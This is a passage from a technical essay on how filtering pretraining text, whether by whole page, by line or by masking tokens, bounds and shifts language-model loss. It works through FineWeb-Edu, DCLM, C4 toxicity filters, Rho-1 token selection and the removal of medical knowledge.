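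Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, proved the per-token form of this bound for test-time filtering. In this kind of filtering, a program generates a text with a language model, scores it with a toxicity classifier and tries again if the text fails. In the version they analyze, the program accepts a failing text with a small probability ε, so that it eventually stops. Accepted texts follow the distribution p(x) c(x) / Z, where p is the language model and c(x) is the probability of accepting text x. This is the formula for a filtered corpus, with c in place of a.

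Their Observation 1 says that this procedure never increases the loss per token by more than

−(1/n) ln ε,

where n is the length of the document in tokens. The proof is the one above, divided by n. With ε at one in 100 million, the bound is 18.4 nats per document, or 0.018 nats per token on a document of 1,000 tokens. A filter 10,000 times more lenient, with ε at one in 10,000, only halves it.

The result holds for any language model and any classifier, even a badly biased one. Welbl and colleagues also connect it to training data. If a language model matched its data exactly, training a second model on its filtered outputs would amount to training on the filtered original data, because the outputs would follow the same distribution as that data.

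### Ceilings for real filters

Calculating a ceiling requires the share of documents kept, but Penedo and colleagues report sizes in tokens. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 8.7%. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) sampled 100,000 texts from each of seven web corpora and found a mean length of 700 tokens in FineWeb and 1,059 in FineWeb-Edu. Dividing the totals by these means gives about 21.4 billion pages before the classifier and 1.2 billion after it, so the classifier keeps roughly 5.7% of pages. The token share is higher because the pages it keeps are longer.

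The ceiling is then −ln 0.057, or 2.86 nats per page, which is 0.0027 nats per token for a page of 1,059 tokens. Using the token share instead gives 0.0023, so the conversion makes little difference.

The table gives the same calculation for other filters. Welbl and colleagues removed C4 documents with high scores from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, at three thresholds. The table shows the most lenient and the strictest. For DCLM-baseline, one row covers the quality classifier alone and the other covers the whole pipeline. *DataComp-LM* starts from a pool of 200 billion documents, and the dataset's description, *DCLM-baseline*, gives a final size of 3 billion. The mean lengths come from Mansour and Heckel. For the toxicity filters, the calculation assumes that the surviving pages have the same mean length as all C4 pages.

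| Filter | Documents kept | Ceiling per document (nats) | Mean length (tokens) | Ceiling per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter on C4, lenient | 85% | 0.16 | 477 | 0.0003 |
| Toxicity filter on C4, strict | 22% | 1.51 | 477 | 0.0032 |
| DCLM quality classifier | 10% | 2.30 | 1,235 | 0.0019 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 5.7% | 2.86 | 1,059 | 0.0027 |
| DCLM, whole pipeline | 1.5% | 4.20 | 1,235 | 0.0034 |

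The ceiling depends on the logarithm of the acceptance rate, so it changes slowly as the rate changes. The whole DCLM pipeline keeps a far smaller share of documents than its classifier does alone, but the pipeline's ceiling is less than twice as high.

Length matters more, and it varies greatly between web pages. A few very long pages pull the mean up, but half of the FineWeb-Edu pages in the sample had 597 tokens or fewer, and the most common length was 261. The ceiling is 0.0048 nats per token on a page of 597 tokens and 0.011 on one of 261. On a page of 20 tokens, about the length of a short comment, it would be 0.14, roughly 50 times the ceiling for a page of average length.

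The ceiling applies once per page only if the model's context reaches back to the start of the page. If developers cut a long page into five sequences and the model predicts each without the others, each sequence can bring its own gain, because its presence in the corpus is again evidence that the page passed the filter. The ceiling for one sequence depends on the share of such sequences that the filter keeps, which is close to the share of tokens it keeps. For FineWeb-Edu, this gives about 2.45 nats per sequence, or 0.0012 nats per token with sequences of 2,048 tokens. The ceiling per token stops falling once pages are longer than one sequence.

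### What the gain would cost in compute

A developer could also lower the loss by 0.0027 nats by training a model with roughly 1.3% more parameters. On held-out C4 text, Welbl and colleagues measured a loss of 2.37 nats per token for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2.62 for one with 417 million, a drop of 0.25 nats for 3.4 times as many parameters. If the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of model size between these two points, 1% more parameters lowers it by about 0.002 nats.

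*DataComp-LM* estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With the same amount of text, 1.3% more parameters therefore means 1.3% more compute. The paper's standard run for a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes 240 hours on an H100 processor, so the extra parameters would add about three hours.

This comes from only two models, both small by current standards. For larger models, the same gain would take a larger percentage increase in compute, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If a large model's loss were 0.2 nats per token above the entropy of its training text, and this excess fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15 (both numbers are invented), removing 0.0027 nats of the excess would take about 9.5% more compute. The ceiling stays the same as models improve, but the excess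 shrinks, so the filter can account for a growing share of what a model still has to learn.

On very short pages, the filter could matter even for a small model. The ceiling of 0.14 nats per token on a 20-token page is more than half the difference in loss between Welbl and colleagues' two models.

### Ideal predictors and trained models

The ceiling applies to the difference in loss between an ideal predictor of the base text and an ideal predictor of the filtered text. A real model learns only an approximation of q, directly from its training corpus, so the ceiling does not limit the difference in loss between a model trained on filtered text and one trained on unfiltered text.

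That difference can be much larger. Mansour and Heckel trained models with 160 million parameters on different corpora, using 3.2 billion tokens for each model. On FineWeb-Edu text, the model trained on FineWeb had a loss about 0.20 nats per token higher than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which is more than 70 times the ceiling.

Knowledge of which pages pass probably explains little of this gap. A similar ceiling applies to imperfect models, because Welbl and colleagues' formula holds for any language model. If a program discards every text from a model that fails the filter, this can lower the loss by at most −ln of the share of the model's texts that pass. On a FineWeb-Edu page of average length, 0.20 nats per token adds up to about 210 nats. For the filter to explain the whole gap, the FineWeb model's texts would have to pass only about once in 10^91 attempts. More than one in 20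 FineWeb pages passes, and texts from even a weak imitation of those pages should pass far more often than once in 10^91 attempts.

The limits of small models are a better explanation. A model trained on 3.2 billion tokens of educational pages has trained on much more of this kind of text than one trained mostly on shopping pages and forum posts. With unlimited data and capacity, the second model would also learn to predict educational pages well, and the gap would shrink to the ceiling. A measured gap between two trained models therefore combines the effect of selection on the target with the ordinary effect of training on a different mix of inputs.

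### Large changes on single tokens

The average reduction in loss can also be small when the prediction of one token changes a lot. Knowing the filter can lower the total loss on an accepted FineWeb-Edu page by 2.86 nats, and the proof allows all of that reduction to fall on one token. That token's probability would then be multiplied by about 17, for example from 5% to 87%, while every other prediction on the page stayed the same. The average reduction over 1,059 tokens would still be 0.0027 nats.

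Gains and losses on the same page can also cancel. In the earlier curly-bracket example, a loss and a gain, each more than 2 nats, left a net gain of only 0.03 nats, the ceiling for that rule. The ceiling limits only the total for the page, so individual predictions can move far from their base values even when the total is low.

Only a limited share of accepted pages can go through such a large loss. If 57,000 of a million base pages pass the filter, the chance of passing starts at 5.7%. Even if all million pages reached a point where their chance was 0.57% or less, a tenth of its starting value, at most 5,700 of them would go on to pass, which is a tenth of the accepted pages. In general, at most one accepted page in k ever reaches a point where its chance of passing has fallen to 1/k of its starting value. The running total therefore falls below −2.30 nats at some point on at most a tenth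 of accepted pages, and below −4.61 nats on at most a hundredth.

This limit does not apply to rejected pages or to prompts that users write. A prefix that is rare in accepted text has little weight in the average loss, even if the filter greatly changes the prediction that follows it.

### Loss and behavior

The ideal predictors of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu differ more noticeably in the text they would generate than in their losses. About 5.7% of pages generated from the ideal predictor of FineWeb would pass the FineWeb-Edu classifier, compared with all pages generated from the ideal predictor of FineWeb-Edu. On FineWeb-Edu text, their losses differ by 0.0027 nats per token.

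A long page can become 17 times as likely while its loss per token barely changes, because the loss averages over tokens and a writer chooses a topic about once per page. The factor of 17 lowers the page's total loss by 2.86 nats, whether the page has 20 tokens or 20,000.

Welbl and colleagues raise this point as a warning about measuring bias. They imagine a classifier that flags as toxic any text that mentions female actors. Suppose such a filter accepts texts about actresses with a probability of one in 10,000 and accepts everything else. If actresses appear in 1% of a model's texts before filtering, they appear in about one in a million afterward. The loss on a text about an actress rises by only 9.2 nats, or 0.009 nats per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. The model has almost stopped writing about actresses, but someone comparing losses might conclude that it still covers the subject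 well.

Welbl and colleagues tested a filter that generates four texts and keeps the one that scores as least toxic. They calculated upper limits on how much this raises the loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The limits were between 0.09 and 0.13 nats per token for all six groups. They caution that these figures don't show that the filter treats the groups alike, because even an extremely biased classifier can have little effect on the loss per token.

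They think the same caution applies to training-set filters, where a large gap in loss can show that the bias is strong, but a small gap is not evidence that it is weak.

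## Filters that remove lines or single tokens

A filter that judges whole pages makes one decision per page, so knowing it can lower the loss by at most −ln Z nats per page. Some filters decide line by line or token by token instead. The ceiling is still minus the logarithm of the share kept, but it now applies to each line or token:

| Unit | Share kept | Ceiling per unit (nats) | Tokens per unit | Ceiling per token (nats) |
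|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page (FineWeb-Edu classifier) | 5.7% | 2.86 | 1,059 | 0.0027 |
| Line (illustration) | 30% | 1.20 | 25 | 0.048 |
| Token (illustration) | 80% | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |

The token filter discards the least text and has by far the highest ceiling per token.

### C4's rule about the ends of lines

The C4 pipeline deletes every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a terminal punctuation mark, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The second row of the table illustrates such a rule with invented numbers. If 30% of lines pass and each surviving line has 25 tokens, the result is 1.20 / 25, or about 0.05 nats per token. In a test on one crawl, Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens. A rule could delete 70% of the lines but only 30% of the tokens if the deleted lines had four or five tokens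 each, like headings and menu entries.

The average gain reaches 0.05 nats per token only if the earlier text doesn't help predict whether the next line will pass. Suppose a third of all lines are in articles, where 80% pass, and the rest are in menus, where 5% do. Overall, 30% still pass. But if the earlier text shows whether the line is in an article or a menu, the gain is only 0.22 nats (−ln 0.8) on a surviving article line and 3.00 nats on each of the few surviving menu lines. The average over all surviving lines is 0.53 nats, or 0.021 per token. This is less than half the 0.05 ceiling, but about eight times the ceiling for the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

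Much of the gain can come at the end of a line. Suppose 100 lines begin with "Feeding in winter". Of these, 80 are headings that stop there, and 20 continue with "keeps" and end in a period. The rule deletes all 80 headings, so after "Feeding in winter" the correct probability of a line break falls from 0.8 to 0, and that of "keeps" rises from 0.2 to 1.

Of the C4 rules that Penedo and colleagues tested one at a time, the one that removes lines without end punctuation improved scores the most on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a text. They left it out of FineWeb because it removed too much. Their replacement discards a whole page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and it removed about 10% of the tokens. If it also removes about 10% of the pages, its ceiling is 0.11 nats per page, or 0.00015 per token on a page of 700 tokens.

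Other developers still delete lines. Dolma 3's pipeline removes lines of boilerplate, and the German pipeline in *From Data to Device* has line rules that resemble C4's, with word lists for cookie notices and shopping baskets.

### Deleting a line also edits the page

A line filter joins lines that originally had other text between them, so it produces pages that nobody wrote in that form, whereas a page filter leaves the surviving pages unchanged.

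Suppose 100 pages contain the line "Bees can eat two kinds of food in winter." On 90 of them, the line is followed by a list with the entries "Sugar syrup" and "Fondant", and on 60 of those 90, the line after the list is "Both are cheap." On one other page, "Both are cheap." directly follows the first line. C4's rule deletes the list entries, so "Both are cheap." then directly follows the first line on 61 of the 100 pages. The correct probability that it comes next rises from 1% to 61%, even though every page is still in the corpus.

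In general, if y is a line that passes and c is the text before it, with nothing yet deleted, then

q(y | c) = p(y | c) + Σ p(d, y | c),

where the sum runs over every sequence of deleted lines d that could stand between c and y. In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.60. The earlier formula q(x) = a(x) p(x) / Z does not cover this case, because it can only make existing texts more or less common. The ceiling in the table therefore applies only to the choice of lines. The edit can add more: an ideal predictor of the original pages would lose 4.1 nats more on "Both are cheap." than one that knew about the deletions. If the two lines had never been adjacent in the base text, its loss would be infinite.

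A model trained on text with deleted lines learns to write "Both are cheap." without first naming the two foods. It also has to predict the text after a gap without the information in the deleted lines.

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) measures how much chapter headings, one kind of line that filters delete, help a model predict the prose that follows. The 12 books tested have bare labels as headings, such as "CHAPTER IV." Freeburg gave five existing language models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, passages from inside the chapters, with and without the headings in the preceding text. Removing the headings raised every model's loss on the same prose, by 0.00022 to 0.00058 nats per byte, or roughly 0.001 to 0.002 nats per token at about four bytes per token. Replacing a formatted heading with the same words on a plain line made no measurable difference.

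These effects are small, but a label that gives only a chapter number contains very little information. A list of ingredients or a descriptive heading could matter much more. The models had also trained on ordinary text with headings, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns from a corpus without them. Some headings would pass C4's rule, though Freeburg writes that it discards them all. The first chapter heading in *Moby-Dick*, "CHAPTER 1. Loomings.", has three words and ends in a period.

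### Masking the loss on single tokens

Developers usually filter single tokens by leaving them in the text but excluding them from the training loss, which is called loss masking. The model still predicts each masked token, but training does not adjust the model for errors in that prediction.

Let m(cv) be the probability that the loss on token v counts when v follows the prefix c. If r(v | c) is the model's probability for v, the average training loss at this prefix is

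−Σ p(v | c) m(cv) ln r(v | c),

summed over all possible next tokens. The probabilities that minimize it are proportional to p(v | c) m(cv), and dividing by their sum gives

r(v | c) = p(v | c) × m(cv) / M(c),

where M(c) is the share of tokens after c whose loss counts. This is the earlier formula for next-token probabilities with m in place of h.

Suppose "The nurse gave him" continues with "antibiotics" 60% of the time, "tea" 30% and "directions" 10%. If a filter masks "antibiotics" as a medical word, M is 0.4. The correct probabilities become 0 for "antibiotics", 0.75 for "tea" and 0.25 for "directions". Accounting for the filter lowers the loss on unmasked tokens at this position by −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats.

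As with h, the prediction changes only if m differs among the possible next tokens. But if m is zero for all of them, as it may be deep inside a medical passage, the training loss defines no correct prediction.

Unlike loss masking, page filtering also lowers the probability of words that tend to come before the removed text. A filter that discards medical pages makes "The nurse" rarer, because medical text often follows it. Loss masking leaves the phrase's probability unchanged unless "nurse" is itself on the list. It works like the decoding mask that Alpay and Senturk analyzed, which also doesn't account for the text likely to follow each allowed token.

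### Masked tokens and hidden tokens

A token whose loss is masked stays in the prefix. If "antibiotics" is masked in "The nurse gave him antibiotics and left", the model still uses the word as context when it trains on predicting "and left". Developers can prevent this by replacing the word with a special "hidden" token and masking the loss there too. The correct prediction after the hidden token is then an average over the words it could stand for. Unlike a deleted line, the hidden token shows the model where text is missing.

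Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and call the second one removal. They expected masking to keep the context coherent, but saw a risk that the model would learn something about the masked words by using them as context.

Adding deliberate errors to a training corpus shows how much the context can matter. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10% of the tokens with wrong ones and measured how much this raised the loss on clean text. In one version, a small language model chose wrong words that fitted the text before them. These did less harm than random tokens when they appeared only as targets, because they were easier to predict, but more harm when they appeared only as context, because they were more misleading.

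Yuan and colleagues then masked the loss only at the positions with plausible errors. This undid none of the harm in either of the two models they tested, and made one slightly worse. Masking also removed a tenth of the models' targets. Keeping the loss and adding an input signal that marked each wrong token as unreliable undid about 40% of the harm. Medical words are not errors, so leaving them in the context should make the surrounding text easier to predict. But the experiment confirms that a token with a masked loss can still influence what a model learns.

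### Choosing tokens by their loss

The best-known early method of token selection chooses tokens by how badly the model predicts them. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first tracked the losses of individual tokens while a model trained on web pages about mathematics. The loss fell notably on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

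They concluded that much of the training effort was wasted, and developed a method that focuses on tokens the model could still learn. They train a reference model on high-quality text, then calculate an excess loss for each token:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

The program trains the model to predict only the tokens with the highest excess loss, 60% of them for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but all tokens stay in the context.

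The excess loss of a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the reference model's probability for it to the training model's. The selection therefore depends on the target, and it changes as the model learns. In the bee example, suppose "First" and "Our" each follow the opening sentence half the time, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If training used only tokens with positive excess loss, a model that started at 0.5 for each would train only on "First". Once its probability for "First" passed 0.8, the excess loss of "First" would turn negative and that of "Our" positive, so training would lower that probability again. The model would settle at the reference model's 0.8, although "First" follows only half the time in the corpus. The actual method ranks tokens within a batch, so its cutoff need not be zero, but it has the same tendency.

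Lin and colleagues named the resulting models Rho-1. After training on 15 billion tokens, the smaller model averaged 38.1% on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, compared with 21.6% for the same model trained on all tokens. The larger one reached 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Some of this improvement probably comes from the half a billion tokens of curated mathematics used to train the reference model, which the ordinary models were not trained on. Without high-quality reference data, the method improved average results by at most 3.3%.

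A newer method selects in the opposite direction. *Surprise Masking* (2026) aims to keep private data out of a fine-tuned model by excluding tokens to which a model assigns low probability. This also selects tokens by their prediction error. If a token correctly has a probability of 1% after some prefix, masking it every time would remove that probability.

### Removing medical text

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering can keep a model from learning one area of knowledge while leaving neighboring areas intact. They tried to remove medicine and preserve biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, giving larger models proportionally more text.

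They first labeled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker activity, to cover phrases such as "insert the catheter". This was too slow for the whole corpus, so they trained a smaller classifier on the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. It disagrees with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

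A document classifier trained for comparison marked 18% of documents as medical. Only about half of the tokens in those documents had a medical label, so discarding the documents also removed a lot of other text. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so at least 59% contained some and still passed the filter.

Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. When the two methods gave the same loss on medical articles, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology articles, so it could remove as much of the model's medical knowledge with less damage to its knowledge of biology.

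### What the compute slowdown measures

For the largest models, the compute slowdown on medical text was over 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Rathi and Radford calculate the slowdown by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text, then dividing the filtered model's compute by that estimate.

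If each model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. On medical text, the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters is about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and the one trained with token removal is about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The smallest model Rathi and Radford report has 61 million parameters, so the exact ratio for token removal may depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models. The slowdown also grows with model size, because unfiltered models improve faster on medical text than filtered ones as compute increases.

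A high loss on medical text could mean that the model has learned little medicine, or that it has learned to assign medical text a low probability. With document filtering, the second explanation can account for very little of the loss. Suppose 5% of medical documents get past the classifier. By the earlier bound on harm, a predictor with complete medical knowledge that also accounted for the filter would lose at most −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, per document, which is 0.003 nats per token on a document of 1,000 tokens. The gap between Welbl and colleagues' two models, which differ less in size, was 0.25 nats per token, about 80 times as much.

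This bound is much weaker for token filtering, because the predictor can lose that much on every medical token. If one medical token in ten escapes the filter, the limit is 2.3 nats per medical token. The medical test set also consists of the kind of tokens the filter removes, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that measuring loss therefore favors masking.

Their test of delayed filtering gives better evidence. When they started masking 40% of the way through training, filtering became about ten times less effective. The remaining 60% should have been ample time to learn which tokens no longer counted, but the models had already learned some medicine before masking began. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, where a general tendency to avoid medical words would have affected right and wrong answers alike.

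## Measuring the filter's effect on accepted and rejected text

The cleanest way to measure a filter's effect on a model's predictions is to train two models with the same architecture, number of tokens and compute, one on a random sample of the base text and the other on text that passes the filter. Scoring both models on held-out text the filter would keep and held-out text it would discard gives four average losses.

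### What the four losses should show

Suppose the base pages are each 1,000 tokens long, half of them explanations and half advertisements. The filter keeps every explanation and one advertisement in ten, so Z is 0.55. The table gives the losses, in nats per token, of two ideal predictors. The first row is invented, and the second follows from the formula for the gain on a document.

| Predictor of | Explanations (accepted) | Advertisements (mostly rejected) |
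|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 2.5000 | 2.8000 |
| Filtered text | 2.4994 | 2.8017 |

The first row shows how predictable each kind of text is to a predictor that doesn't account for the filter. Advertisements are 0.3 nats harder to predict in this example. The filter's effect is the change down each column. The loss on an explanation falls by −ln 0.55, or 0.60 nats per page, and the loss on an advertisement rises by ln(0.55/0.1), or 1.70 nats per page.

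Filtering can lower a real model's loss on accepted text and raise its loss on rejected text even if the model has learned nothing about which pages pass. A model with limited capacity or data fits the most common kinds of training text best, which is the effect of covariate shift. Both explanations therefore predict the same changes in loss.

The size of the change helps distinguish the effect of accounting for the filter from the effect of imperfect learning. The gain from accounting for the filter is a fixed amount per document, so the gain per token should halve when documents are twice as long. This gain should also remain as models improve, while a gap caused by limited learning should shrink. Accounting for a hard filter never raises the total loss on an accepted document, so any rise in a trained model's loss there must come from imperfect learning.

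A filter leaves less text to train on, so training the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens takes some care. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trains its filtered models for slightly more than one pass over their data, to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. Its stricter filter removes only 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, so little text repeats. If a filter removed 90%, repetition would be a serious confound unless the developers could draw on a larger pool of text.

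One experiment in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) avoids repetition by replacing what it discards. Its filter removes each chess game that contains a check with probability γ and takes another game from the stream instead. The density of moves made in check, relative to unfiltered games, is then

(1 − γ) / (0.058 + 0.942 × (1 − γ)).

The ratio a(x)/Z applies here too. A check occurs in 94.2% of games, so the filter has to discard 99.4% of those games to reduce checks to a tenth of their usual density. That makes Z about 0.064 and the ceiling 2.75 nats per game, or 0.034 per move in an 80-move game. The per-move ceiling is more than ten times the per-token ceiling for FineWeb-Edu, so the effect should be easier to detect.

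The chess design compares this filter, which discards whole games, with runs that train on fewer of the moves made in check. It scores both on the moves before the first check. Only the filter should make moves that tend to lead to a check rarer, so comparing the two on these earlier moves can isolate selection on the target better than an average over all text.

Many published measurements fill only some of the four cells. For example, the compute slowdown that Rathi and Radford report for medical text comes only from the rejected column.

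### Why the unfiltered model is needed

A filtered model's raw loss on rejected text can be misleading because some rejected text is very easy to predict. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, measured how predictable rejected text was while building a corpus of European Portuguese from the national web archive. They used four existing language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare 10,000 of the worst documents that each of their rule-based filters had removed with 10,000 random documents that had passed all the rules.

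Two of the filters remove documents with problems such as missing punctuation, too many line breaks or odd word lengths, and these documents were harder to predict than the accepted ones. The repetition filter removed the documents that were easiest of all to predict, since a model can predict a phrase it has already read several times. They had the lowest loss per byte and the highest share of tokens predicted correctly.

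One of the four models, OLMo 2, was trained on English. It had the highest loss on every group of Portuguese text, but the order of the groups was the same. Vinagre and colleagues conclude that the order reflects the text itself rather than a model's exposure to Portuguese. Someone who measured only a filtered model could easily have concluded that it had learned to avoid two kinds of rejected text and favor the third. The team also chose the worst documents, which made the groups differ more than typical removed documents would.

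Two of the four models in the study, EuroLLM and AMALIA, are close to a matched pair, because AMALIA is EuroLLM trained further on text from this corpus. AMALIA has a markedly lower loss on the accepted documents. But it has also trained on more European Portuguese than EuroLLM, and there is no third model trained further on the unfiltered archive, so the improvement could come from the language, the source or the filter.

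Predictability doesn't closely follow quality scores within accepted text either. AMALIA correctly predicted 68% of tokens in documents that a quality classifier had rated as medium, and 63% in those it had rated as high. Vinagre and colleagues suggest that this is because AMALIA was trained on more medium-quality text, but that text may also be easier to predict.

### C4 filtered for toxicity

In the experiment closest to the full design, Welbl and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions of it they had filtered by Perspective API score. All the models used the same batch size and trained for 300,000 steps. The table gives their losses in nats per token on three kinds of held-out text.

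| Training text | Share of C4 kept | C4, score below 0.1 | C4, score 0.5 or higher | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The threshold of 0.1 gives the best test because the filter would then keep every document in the least toxic group. The filtered model's loss on these documents is 2.32, compared with 2.30 for the unfiltered model, so filtering brought no gain on accepted text. This is weak evidence against the argument that models learn the filter, because the largest possible gain is smaller than the table's rounding of 0.01. A filter that keeps 57% of documents can lower the loss by at most 0.56 nats per document, or 0.0012 per token at C4's average length. If the small rise of 0.02 is real, it must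 come from imperfect learning.

The strictest filter raised the loss on the least toxic group by 0.17, but this filter no longer accepts the whole group. About 57% of C4 documents score up to 0.1 and only 22% score up to 0.05, so the filter would reject roughly 61% of the group. A rise of about 0.28 on the rejected part would produce that average increase even if the loss on the accepted part had not changed.

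The same filter also hurt the model more generally, raising its loss on Wikipedia articles by 0.27. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict a word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A smaller model, with 417 million parameters, trained on unfiltered text scored 41.9%. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller training sets, so the most likely cause is that the remaining text was less varied.

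On the most toxic text, the loss rose at every threshold, by 0.54, 0.66 and 0.90 nats. With the threshold at 0.1, the filtered model's loss is 0.96 nats higher on the most toxic text than on the least toxic. A third of that difference, 0.32 nats, is also present in the unfiltered model, so it is not an effect of the filter.

The remaining rise could mean that the model has learned to treat toxic text as improbable, or that it never learned the patterns in such text. On a page of average length, 0.66 nats per token adds up to about 315 nats. If the filtered model could predict the content of toxic pages as well as the unfiltered one, and differed only in how rare it took them to be, it would have to assign them a probability about 10^137 times lower. This does not rule out the first explanation, because under a hard filter an ideal predictor can assign rejected text an arbitrarily low probability.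 But it makes the second explanation much more plausible for most of the rise.

Losses on individual tokens would be better evidence than averages. If filtering only made the model assign a low probability to a page turning toxic, its loss should be high where that happens and then return to about the unfiltered model's level, because the preceding text now shows what kind of page it is. If filtering made the model worse at predicting toxic text even in a toxic context, its loss should stay above the unfiltered model's throughout the toxic text.

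### Dialects and groups of people

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether filtering made text by or about some groups of people harder to predict. On Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, the unfiltered model had almost equal losses, 3.414 and 3.412. Training on filtered text raised both losses, but more for sentences about women. Of four ethnic groups, Hispanic Americans were the subject of the sentences the unfiltered model predicted best (a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), yet filtering raised their loss the most, so it did not just widen existing gaps.

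Filtering widened an existing gap in loss between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American Language and 4.77 on tweets in what the study calls White Aligned English, and filtering increased the loss more for African American Language. Perspective API gives a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of the African American Language tweets and 15.4% of the White Aligned English tweets, so a toxicity filter probably removes more of the web pages that resemble the African American Language tweets.

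The filters in this experiment were also unusually strict. Welbl and colleagues note that content moderation calls for thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9. Thresholds of 0.2 and below remove many documents that the classifier can't label confidently, probably including many that it misjudges because of dialect or identity words.

Wikipedia sentences about actors are rarely toxic, so many of them would presumably pass the filter. If they do, filtering has raised the loss on accepted text, which knowledge of a hard filter cannot do. A model that has read fewer pages about Hispanic Americans, because the filter removed many of them, will be worse at predicting a harmless sentence about this group.

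Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger gaps with other methods of reducing toxicity. They applied the methods to an existing model, GPT-2 medium, and measured perplexity on tweets that Perspective API had rated nontoxic. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". These are increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token.

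Another method combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model, at an adjustable strength. Without this method, perplexity on tweets in African American Language was about three times as high as on tweets in White-Aligned English, a gap of 1.1 nats per token. At high strength, it was almost 400 times as high, a gap of 6 nats. Each tweet had a version in both dialects, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap.

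Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labeled comments these methods rely on. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and many insults are aimed at minorities, so words for these groups become associated with toxicity. A corpus filter's classifier can make the same errors. But only one of the tested methods, further training on nontoxic comments, resembles filtering a corpus, so the sizes of these gaps can't be assumed to apply to corpus filtering.

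### FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu

Mansour and Heckel trained 160-million-parameter models on different web corpora, and these models provide all four losses for a quality filter, at least approximately. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu suit this comparison because they went through the same text extraction and rules before the educational classifier. The table gives perplexities for the models trained on these two corpora and for a third model, trained on an equal mixture of seven web corpora that includes FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

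| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| FineWeb | 34.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| Wikipedia (WikiText-103) | 44.6 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
| Varied sources (Paloma) | 54.3 | 66.3 | 41.2 |

On FineWeb-Edu text, the gap between the first two models is ln 28.9 − ln 23.7, or 0.198 nats per token. The limits of small models best explain this gap, which is more than 70 times the ceiling.

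The mixture model's loss supports this explanation. About a tenth of the pages in its training text come from FineWeb-Edu, because the seven corpora contribute equal numbers of tokens and FineWeb-Edu pages are longer than average. An ideal predictor of the mixture would give each FineWeb-Edu page at least a tenth of the probability that a specialist gives it, so its loss would be at most about 2.3 nats per page higher than the specialist's, or 0.002 per token. The real mixture model's loss is 0.108 nats per token higher than the FineWeb-Edu model's, about 50 times as much. At this size, having less training text of one kind evidently raises a model's loss far more than it would raise an ideal predictor's.

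On FineWeb text, by contrast, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss 0.27 nats higher than the FineWeb model's. This gap slightly understates the effect on rejected text, because about 9% of FineWeb's tokens are on pages that pass the classifier. If the FineWeb-Edu model's loss is still 0.20 nats lower on those pages, it must be about 0.32 nats higher on the rest.

The FineWeb model also has a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu text than on FineWeb text, by 0.17 nats. For the FineWeb-Edu model, the difference is 0.64 nats, so more than a quarter of it would appear without the filter.

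In the Wikipedia row, the FineWeb-Edu model does slightly worse, although WikiText-103 consists of well-rated encyclopedia articles that an educational classifier would probably keep. This is harder to reconcile with a general advantage on accepted text. The model's training seems to help with pages that closely resemble its training pages, but not with educational writing in general.

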